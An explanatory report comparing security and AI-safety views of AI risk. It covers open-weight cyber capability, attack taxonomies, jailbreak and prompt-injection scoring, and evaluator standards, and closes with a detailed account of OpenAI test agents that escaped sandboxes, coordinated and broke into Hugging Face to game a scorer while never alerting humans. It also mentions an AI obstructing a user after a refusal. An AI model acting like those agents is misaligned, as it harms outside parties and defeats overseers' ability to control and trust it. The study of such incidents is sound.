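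The third step is the weakest. It may be true of skilled attackers, but many people worry about unskilled attackers who could suddenly do what only experts could before. In Lawfare's security newsletter, Uren (2026) writes that AI is lowering the barriers for attackers, and reports a recent warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance about the growing speed and scale of attacks. Saxe replies that criminals have had AI capable of writing convincing scams for several years without transforming their operations. That is some evidence about fraud, but a model that writes a more convincing email does less of the attacker's work than one that builds an exploit.

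The claim that attackers avoid closed models is only partly right. Anthropic caught a Chinese state-backed group using Claude in 2025. But Cisco Talos says state-sponsored groups that companies had banned moved to models on their own computers, as Saxe would predict.

### How long a head start lasts

Saxe's fourth step depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which several groups have measured. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compared models on an index of cybersecurity skill in October 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared two models on simulated networks. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured general ability.

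| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Cybersecurity | Several | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, late 2026 | Cybersecurity | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

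The cybersecurity estimates support Saxe's "few months". But a six-month gap is still useful if defenders can fix a lot of software in that time. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and Project Glasswing was based on the same reasoning.

Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to find a flaw in booking software that hospitals use. The software's maker has vetted access to the model, uses it to find the flaw, and releases a fix in March. An open-weight model that can find the same flaw arrives in July. A hospital that installs the fix in April is protected three months before attackers can use the open-weight model to find the flaw. A hospital that updates only in December is vulnerable for five months. If attackers had been able to use the closed model freely from January, the first hospital would have been vulnerable for three months and the second for eleven.

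Now suppose a smaller clinic wrote its own booking system and has no vetted access. Its programmer could have found the flaw in January, but the restriction delays this until July, when attackers can find it too. The clinic loses its head start and is in a similar position to the developer whose agent refused to fix his product.

Under Saxe's plan, the clinic's programmer would have access in January and the company would watch for attackers. Everyone would be better off if monitoring caught nearly all of them; otherwise, both hospitals would be worse off. Saxe and Anthropic both want defenders to benefit first, but they disagree about how many people can have access before the attackers among them do serious damage.

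### The disclosures of October 2026

In April 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, criticised alarm about a future open-weight model as capable as Mythos. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he conceded that the risk to computer systems was much more tangible than the risks in earlier arguments about open models. By early autumn, GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert then went further, suggesting that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April.

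A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October, including one called PHP2Shell and another involving GitLab, a service where programmers store their code. People began calling it "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions.

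In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier view but says he is nervous about it and is not a cybersecurity expert. He no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word, since the software industry faces an expensive change in how it works. But he still distinguishes a period in which technology companies have to work much harder from one in which public infrastructure fails. He writes that the chaos has so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products. He notes that cryptocurrency companies have always suffered many thefts, so the Binance case is a poor guide to the wider danger.

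October's wave of disclosures is hard to interpret because a flaw can be disclosed without having been used in an attack. The wave shows Saxe's plan working if defenders used AI to find the flaws and makers repaired them, but it shows the danger of spreading the capability if attackers found them first. Probably both happened, and Lambert reports an increase in hacks as well as disclosures. The wave also doesn't show how much open-weight models contributed, since attackers might have used closed ones. It does weaken Saxe's remark in July that "the sky is not falling", because he supported it with the absence of any sudden change.

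In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) and his co-host asked why cybersecurity experts discussed recent events so differently from AI experts. Security practitioners may be more used to emergencies because they have lived through many waves of serious flaws.

### The case for restriction

The best argument for restricting access starts from the fact that people repair software slowly. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the maker has written a fix and users have installed it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Jaeho Lee, 2026) describes a test on Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive them. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help attackers before users receive it. Lambert points out that an attacker would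 still have to get people to visit a malicious website, so the exploit is only one stage of an attack.

Small organisations also can't keep up. Saxe is right that defenders outnumber attackers, but a bank's security team can't repair a clinic's server, and attackers can choose the clinic. His list of what defenders should fix includes exposed control pages, accounts that need only a password, and old software with known flaws. Many of these problems persist because nobody has had the time or money to deal with them. In *Securing the Frontier*, Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology argues for preparation instead of panic but says that nobody knows how bad the backlog of old systems is. An open letter from leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others warned in August that hospitals were among the likely targets, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech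 leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* (2026).

Finally, a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. If it is unsure whether publishing the weights or restricting access is safer, it has good reason to start with restricted access. It could begin with fifty vetted users and add thousands more the next month.

Weak safeguards on current open-weight models make this more worrying. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. They work for a company that competes with open models, so they have an interest in this conclusion, although they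 acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

The argument about irreversible release is much stronger against publishing weights than against wide access to a hosted model, which a company can withdraw. It therefore doesn't defeat Saxe's main proposal, but it does count against his call for stronger American open models. His worry about Chinese control doesn't fully answer that objection. As AISI notes, a model's maker can't change a copy that someone else is running, so any hidden danger would have to be in the model when it was downloaded.

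Opponents reply that restraint by one company or country can't stop the spread of such AI. Uren thinks progress in open-weight models has made the debate over restricting Mythos moot, and Saxe doubts that the United States and China could cooperate well enough to halt the spread. Others object to the concentration of power. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current restrictions excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. Matthew Petti, in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that AI safety advocates would leave the public without the technology it needs to defend itself. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues on practical grounds that open models give defenders the same class of tools that attackers have.

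People who worry about AI takeover don't all favour restricting open models to prevent hacking. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a hostile superintelligence would hide its plans until it was ready, so people have to prepare before they see any harm. It argues that criminal hacking would cause visible damage, possibly billions of dollars' worth, and society could respond then. Someone who expects attacks on hospitals might find that too relaxed, since a late response doesn't help patients already harmed.

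### Could guardrails make models misbehave?

In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, simeon_c (2026) suggests that strict safeguards have another drawback, because training a model to resist misuse can itself make it misaligned. This hypothesis is untested. simeon_c had long expected such a problem, and says the clearest example so far is an incident in which an AI system obstructed simeon_c's co-founder.

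simeon_c argues that developers have to make a model resist persistent and sophisticated manipulation, and compares the result to trauma. The model becomes so wary of anything near a forbidden subject that it may treat a legitimate user as a threat and work against them. simeon_c also tentatively suggests that filters outside the model might have a similar effect if they end an agent's run whenever they trigger.

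The main evidence that strict safeguards contribute to misbehaviour is that many recent incidents involved cybersecurity. A simpler possible explanation is that developers often test agents on hacking tasks, where the agents have tools, targets and a reason to get past barriers. Misbehaviour would be common in these tasks even without strict safeguards.

simeon_c proposes experiments that could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could give a model a series of tasks, from some with no connection to cybersecurity to some close to hacking, and measure how often it acted against its user. They could then compare versions of the model with strong and weak safeguards. If the hypothesis is right, misbehaviour should rise steeply near the forbidden subjects, and more so in the version with strong safeguards. If both versions misbehaved equally, the tasks would be the likelier cause.

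simeon_c also wants OpenAI and Anthropic to check what share of recent serious attacks used their models. If closed models were behind more than half of all such attacks, the author would remove the cyber safeguards built into them, on the grounds that they were failing to stop attackers while still distorting the models. An advocate of restriction could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figure, because it would mean that attackers had not found open-weight models good enough to replace closed ones.

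## Attempts at a shared vocabulary

simeon_c wants to know what share of serious attacks used closed models. To find out, investigators at many organisations would have to record attacks in the same way. Security practitioners have had common names for software flaws since 1999. Government agencies, nonprofits and evaluators are now trying to agree on terms for AI, but most of their lists start from an attacker, so they describe an email assistant that has been hijacked much better than one that has made a mistake.

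### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

The US standards institute, NIST, publishes a detailed list of attacks on learning systems under the number AI 100-2. The six authors of the March 2025 edition come from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the US and UK AI institutes. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. For systems that generate text or images, they list four main goals:

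- **Availability:** stopping other people from using the system.
- **Integrity:** making it work against its intended purpose and for the attacker's.
- **Privacy:** getting at restricted information.
- **Misuse:** getting round limits that the owner placed on its output.

The first three attacker goals are close to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of ordinary computer security, and the fourth covers jailbreaks. Each type of attack has a code. Prompt injection (NISTAML.018) appears under all four goals because attackers can use it for any of them.

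The categories of access are useful for describing attacks on the hospital's email assistant. A patient who types an attack into the assistant has "query access". A stranger who plants instructions in a document the assistant will read has "resource control". Someone at the supplier who can alter the model itself has "model control".

Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy, so their taxonomy has no code for the missed email about chest pain. They also make no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable, though a safety engineer would need one. The taxonomy lists "misaligned outputs" under integrity violations, which it defines by the attacker's aim. An AI safety researcher would use "misaligned" for a model that goes wrong with no attacker involved.

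### ATLAS and the OWASP lists

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS copies the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary networks. In both, a tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage, such as getting in or taking data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS also has case studies that show which techniques attackers or researchers combined.

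The catalogue has grown quickly as companies have started using AI agents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS*, an outside summary, lists 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.4.0, from early 2026. The September version also began grading techniques by evidence, so readers can distinguish attacks that have worked only in a laboratory from those with stronger support. This grading partly answers Gilmer and Apruzzese's complaint that researchers studied attackers nobody had encountered.

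ATLAS reflects the assumptions of security practitioners, since every entry belongs to an adversary with a goal. Practitioners can also use it directly. MITRE (2026) describes playbooks for rehearsing attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version of ATT&CK, the older catalogue, added techniques that target or use AI. It also added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

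Volunteers at OWASP, a software security nonprofit that writes for developers, released the 2025 edition of their top ten risks for language-model applications in November 2024. The ten are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, supply-chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, careless handling of a model's output, excessive agency, leaked system prompts, weaknesses in the indexes that models search, misinformation, and unbounded consumption of computing resources.

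Two of the risks on OWASP's list for language model applications can arise without an attacker. "Excessive agency" means that an application has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires, whatever causes the model to go wrong. "Misinformation" includes false information that the model makes up. A separate OWASP list for agents, published in December 2025, ends with "rogue agents", which depart from their intended function. OWASP therefore covers more of AI safety researchers' concerns than NIST's taxonomy does, but it gives developers a checklist without a way to measure how much risk remains.

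### CISA's case for ordinary software testing

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, argued in November 2024 that AI red teaming is part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and that TEVV for AI is part of TEVV for software. On this view, people who test AI should build on decades of software practice instead of inventing a separate discipline.

The agency answered the objection that AI is different mainly by arguing that software testers have long dealt with safety as well as security. It cited the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s whose software faults caused massive overdoses in patients. Some of those faults appeared only when an operator typed at a certain speed, so unpredictable failure is not new to software either.

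Although this position comes from a security agency, it covers accidents better than a list of attacks does. A tester who follows it would check whether the hospital's assistant misses urgent emails as well as whether a stranger can hijack it. The comparison is weaker for repair, because engineers could find the faulty code in the Therac-25, while a developer may not know why a model misjudges chest pain.

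CISA's use of "red teaming" also conflicts with how some practitioners use it. CISA uses the term for outside safety and security evaluation, but Sven Cattell, who ran the DEF CON contests, wants to reserve it for the search for problems nobody has thought of.

NIST is still working out what TEVV for AI should involve. Its *Outline* for a standard asked reviewers how its approach would fit with testing practices outside AI. ANSI (2026), which coordinates American standards, announced in August that NIST wanted comments on a framework for evaluating everything from statistical models to agents.

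### How a software flaw gets a number and a score

The CVE programme gives each publicly known software vulnerability an identifier, so that everybody can tell they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE runs the programme with money from CISA. For the flaw that lets any patient open any other patient's file, suppose the hospital bought its website from a software company. The process would go like this:

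1. The finder reports the flaw to the company. Many large makers are CVE numbering authorities, which may assign identifiers for their own products. If this one isn't, the finder can go to an authority with a wider remit.
2. The authority decides whether the report describes a vulnerability and reserves an identifier made up of the year and a number.
3. It publishes a record that names the product, the affected versions and the type of flaw.
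4. The authority or another organisation rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023. Version 3.1, from 2019, remains common and is simple enough to work out by hand. Its formula turns the answers to a few questions into numbers. For the hospital flaw, the attacker works over the network (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), has an ordinary login (0.62) and needs no help from a victim (0.85):

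Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.8

The formula then combines the losses of confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*). Each counts as 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

The attacker can read every file but change nothing, so *C* is 0.56 and the others are 0, which makes the impact about 3.6. The total, rounded up to the next tenth, is 6.5, or "medium". If the impact is zero, the whole score is zero.

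### Scoring a jailbreak

Suppose a jailbreak gets a commercial chatbot to explain how to poison someone. The jailbreak works in 3 percent of attempts and stops working when the company updates the model.

| Field | Hospital website | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Affected version | The release with the missing check | Often unknown, since the company may update the model without announcing it |
| Where the attacker works | Network | Network |
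| Complexity | Low | Unclear |
| Access needed | Ordinary login | Ordinary login |
| Help from a victim | None | None |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | None |
| Loss of integrity | None | Disputed |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
| Fixed version | The release with the check added | Unknown |

Two of these fields decide the score. Qi and colleagues count a jailbreak as a loss of integrity because it disables a guardrail. Someone else could object that the attacker has changed no data and that the software is running as before. The possible scores under version 3.1 are:

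| Loss of integrity | Score if complexity is low | Score if complexity is high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| High | 6.5 | 5.3 |

Two careful assessors could therefore give the same jailbreak a 0 and a 6.5. Its success rate doesn't determine which column to use. Version 3.1 rates complexity as high if an attacker can't succeed at will, which fits an attack that fails 97 times in 100. But if the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a simple program could make them all in minutes. Version 4.0 has a separate yes-or-no field for attacks that may need to be launched several times, so an attack that works 3 percent of the time and one that works 60 percent of the time could get the same answer.

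The update also makes it unclear whether to lower the score. Version 3.1 lets assessors multiply a score by 0.95 once an official fix exists, which would reduce 4.3 to 4.1. But outsiders can't tell whether an update was such a fix, and the company may not know either. Version 4.0 dropped this adjustment.

Neither version's basic score has a field for how dangerous the chatbot's answer was, so a recipe for poison and a rude poem could get the same score. Version 4.0 added a way to record that exploiting a flaw could injure people, as with a medical device, but it fits poorly when the injury depends on what a user later does with some text.

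The CVE programme's rules don't exclude AI, because they forbid numbering authorities to decide a case solely by the type of technology. A flaw must still have some security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or otherwise violating a security policy, and the rules leave the decision largely to the authority responsible for the product. Whether a jailbreak qualifies may depend on whether the model's developer regards "never explain poisoning" as a security policy or a content policy. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from the bug bounty it opened in April 2023, saying they were not separate bugs it could fix directly. It later ran special bounties for jailbreaks that work on many dangerous questions.

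Prompt injections that steal data are much easier to fit into the CVE system. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an outsider extract a company's information by sending an email, and rated it 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. A flaw in a hosted AI product can therefore receive a CVE identifier, as long as it causes a kind of harm that security practitioners already recognise.

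AI-specific scoring schemes fill some of the gaps. A 2025 draft of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System combined the CVSS score with ratings for features that make an agent riskier, including its autonomy, its tools and how unpredictably it behaves. These ratings describe the agent rather than the attack, so the system still has no place for the 3 percent. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, made a scheme for jailbreaks. It scores an attack on how many companies and models it affects, how many forbidden subjects it works on and how good the answers are. These criteria are closer to what an AI safety researcher would ask about, but they measure an attack's breadth and the quality of the answers better than its reliability.

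### Reporting incidents

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, including what happened, who was harmed, how severe the harm was and what the system was for. The framework shares the assumptions of product safety, which focuses first on who was hurt and does not require that anyone intended the harm.

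*When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's own AI site, warns that the framework lacks what security teams need. It contrasts two failures of facial recognition. In one, a system keeps classifying people with certain features as non-human. In the other, people alter their features to become invisible to a home security camera. Both could go into the same report as recognition failures. But to prevent the second from happening again, a security team has to know how easily others could copy the trick, how many people already know it, how common the camera is and whether other products share its parts.

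Those answers also determine how much to publish. The article argues that making everyone answer security's questions would also be a mistake, because investigators of a human rights case would have to document an attack that never took place.

It suggests that the OECD either explicitly exclude security incidents or add fields that apply only when there is an attacker. The second option seems better because people often don't know at first whether an incident involves an attacker. If the hospital's assistant sent test results to the wrong person, the hospital could file a basic report on the first day and complete the security fields later if it found an attack.

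One of the article's premises, that all security incidents are harm events, shows how hard agreement is. Many security practitioners would disagree with it, because they would investigate an intrusion into patient records as an incident even if the intruder left without reading any.

### A standard for outside evaluators

AEF-1 is a standard for the conduct of evaluators, with a checklist for them to fill in. It came out on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, has twelve member organisations, and METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to the text. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped write the standard, groups its own commitments under five headings:

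- **Access:** getting enough access to the model, and disclosing when it was not enough.
- **Conflicts of interest:** taking no money that depends on the results, and letting no AI developer control the evaluator.
- **Autonomy:** choosing the methods and controlling the analysis and the published report.
- **Transparency:** disclosing which tests the evaluator ran, how, and on which version of the model.
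- **Sensitive information:** withholding dangerous details or trade secrets, but never letting a developer hide poor results.

These rules come from AI safety evaluation, where the main fear is that a company will influence the people judging it. Security practitioners have different customs. A cyber red team normally reports privately to the organisation that pays it, and a bug bounty pays only for a successful find. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, rules out any reward contingent on findings. Taken literally, that would exclude bounties, even though they give testers a reason to find faults rather than overlook them.

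The metascientist Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the standard is too weak even on its own terms. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that many of the Forum's members share staff and funders with the AI industry or with effective altruism. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that the checklist asks whether evaluators work for the company at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they have just left it or are discussing a job there, whereas the journal PNAS asks about the previous 48 months. It also notes that the standard forbids control by the company under evaluation but doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor.

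In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". That answer was accurate, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so the case shows a gap in the checklist more than concealment by METR. AEF-1's general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts should cover job talks, but a specific question about them would be harder to overlook.

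### Who uses the terms

CVE identifiers have the most practical force. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and in 2021 it ordered US civilian agencies to fix every flaw on it. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE identifier and a clear remedy, and a jailbreak would usually have neither. NIST's taxonomy, by contrast, is voluntary and sets no legal standard.

Evaluators have begun to use AEF-1 in published work. The AI Evaluator Forum points to Transluce's evaluation of how models handle mental health, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 and SecureBio's principles. These early adopters all belong to the circle that wrote or promoted the standard. The leaders of several AI companies have called for embedded evaluators, but that doesn't commit them to AEF-1's terms. UK AISI (2026) reports that an international network of government institutes has completed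 its first guidance on best practice for outside evaluators.

AI companies' own reports are less uniform. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that system cards, the documents companies publish about new models, vary in how they describe outside evaluators. The companies do use terms such as "jailbreak", "red teaming" and "prompt injection", but they usually report a success rate rather than a severity score.

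Even "prompt injection" has no single meaning. OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of it, while Simon Willison treats them as separate attacks. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, distinguish direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attack comes through material the model reads. If a company reports that 3 percent of prompt injections against its assistant succeeded, a hospital considering the product can't tell whether patients could misuse the assistant or outsiders could use it against patients. The company could show which by labeling the figure "direct" or "indirect," using NIST's terms.

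## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident read as a security failure and as an alignment failure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Most security practitioners blamed a poorly protected test environment, while AI safety researchers were more worried that the agents had recognised the attack as out of bounds and carried on. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026), a report for TIME, describes a clash between the two groups over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

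### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available. The other was a research model, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI used ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent must turn a known flaw into a working exploit, and switched off the filters that normally block such work. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from the internet and the other agents.

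Some tasks were impossible by mistake because the assigned flaw gave no way to reach the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some discovered they could leave messages for one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that used the main message board over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

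The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, collected credentials, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Scientific American reported that month that Hugging Face had found no evidence that the intruder had altered its public models. But the company had to replace every credential and tear down the compromised systems, according to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*.

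Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, after an alert about attacks on its internal systems, and disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Early reports had said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They turned to the scorer because they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent used the assigned flaw, and they expected to fail that check.

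OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The evidence on motive comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. An automated review of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely and found the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI's own report gives a simpler description, that the agents were looking for solutions online.

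Many agents also made some sacrifices for the group. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores, because the results might help the other agents.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, a short time for an event of this size. They could not query the research model, which powered about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the agreed scope left out its safeguards, its response and how training had produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also say that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting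 investigators in affected some of their editing decisions.

The investigators also had far too much to read. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and gave most of them to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that they lied. Around 7 percent of the transcripts also contained false entries that agents had planted as small experiments. The figures for agents and messages are probably about right because they are based on many surviving records, but the findings on motive and deception are less certain.

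### The security reading

*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) sums up the position of many security practitioners in its title. Horatau, a security engineer, calls the incident a "major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". OpenAI took models that were good at finding vulnerabilities and put them in an environment not designed for hostile code. The agents had separate sandboxes but shared an internet-connected service. In Horatau's view, OpenAI trusted the sandboxes. Browser makers, by contrast, assume that somebody will eventually break out of any sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage.

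OpenAI also had several chances to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The main ones in OpenAI's report are these:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using an earlier message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | Did not shut the work down |
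| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | An internal service crashed, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it | Rebuilt the service, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool picked up unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the ExploitGym tests, and shut down the research models by 23 July except for one version found on 29 July |

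The alert of 27 June is the strongest evidence for the security reading, because the monitoring worked. Staff correctly traced the alert to agents that were using an internal service to communicate and to reach other systems, but they let the test continue, and OpenAI doesn't say why. Suspicious network activity may have looked normal in a test of hacking ability, but an AI safety researcher might have been alarmed that isolated agents were talking to each other at all. OpenAI admits that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the message board. It also says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and promises a procedure that names which teams must respond.

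IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes a similar view. IANS's experts add that OpenAI's report leaves open which standards and controls the rest of the industry should adopt.

On 19 July a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Horatau also blames the clean-up after the first compromise for not removing those keys. But OpenAI told the METR and Redwood investigators that it had wiped the service on 6 July, and agents stole a signing key from the rebuilt service on 13 July, so the keys found on 19 July probably came from the second theft. If so, OpenAI's mistake was failing to notice the second break-in, since it had cleaned up the first reasonably well.

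Several experts interviewed by Scientific American agreed that the protection was poor. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agent had "not gone rogue", because it was given a task and cheated to complete it. He called it "probably slightly reckless" to let the agent get so far. Joshua Saxe said that such tests were completely normal, but that OpenAI should probably have cut the test network off from the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised to learn that OpenAI had previously judged each of an agent's actions separately and had only now begun to monitor the whole sequence.

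Security practitioners disagree about how impressive the attack was. At the Black Hat conference in August, an OpenAI researcher called it "a watershed moment for computer security", according to SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026). Horatau replies that most of what OpenAI presents as the models' ability depended just as much on the weak environment. Hugging Face's account, as iTnews reports it, partly supports both views. The agents filled logs with thousands of lines of nonsense, left encryption keys behind and took a clumsy route that no human attacker would have chosen, but they still got in, and OpenAI took about a week to notice.

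### The alignment reading

A weak sandbox explains how the agents could attack Hugging Face, but not why they did. Their instructions were to use only the assigned flaw. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that decided attacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of the task, and many agents wrote that it was not. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", added "However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued with the attack.

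More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account because it considered this manipulation, and the other agent dropped the plan. So the models had some sense of what was wrong, but it rarely changed what they did. In the whole set of transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, but none tried to do so.

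Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended. He and Woodward disagree less than it seems, since neither thinks the agents had developed malicious goals. But Woodward's claim that the agent simply did what it was asked doesn't fit the instructions, which ruled out other methods. Hobbhahn said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

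When the news broke, Scientific American reported that Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, saw the incident as "the problem of misspecified goals". That phrase describes the models' training better than their instructions. OpenAI reviewed the training and found that it had sometimes rewarded the models for this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its software had no function for this. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and received its reward. Cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems both became more common as training went on. This fits what Højmark and colleagues found in OpenAI's o3 model, whose later snapshots sided more with the grader.

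OpenAI had also trained its agents to be persistent, because customers want agents that don't give up on hard problems. In the ExploitGym tests, agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they were allowed to work.

As CyberScoop put it, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. But OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier in its report, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. That is hard to reconcile with the Medicare break-in by another OpenAI agent in June.

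Many AI safety researchers worry most about the next generation of models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) summarises their fear that agents will learn to reason covertly, so such incidents will become more common and more damaging. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) says the incidents show that even the leading companies cannot guarantee a model's alignment in every situation. So far the agents' reasoning has been fairly easy to follow. They often wrote openly about getting past automated checks but hardly ever about deceiving people. An investigator would have learned much less from a model that did the same things without stating its reasons.

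### What would have prevented it

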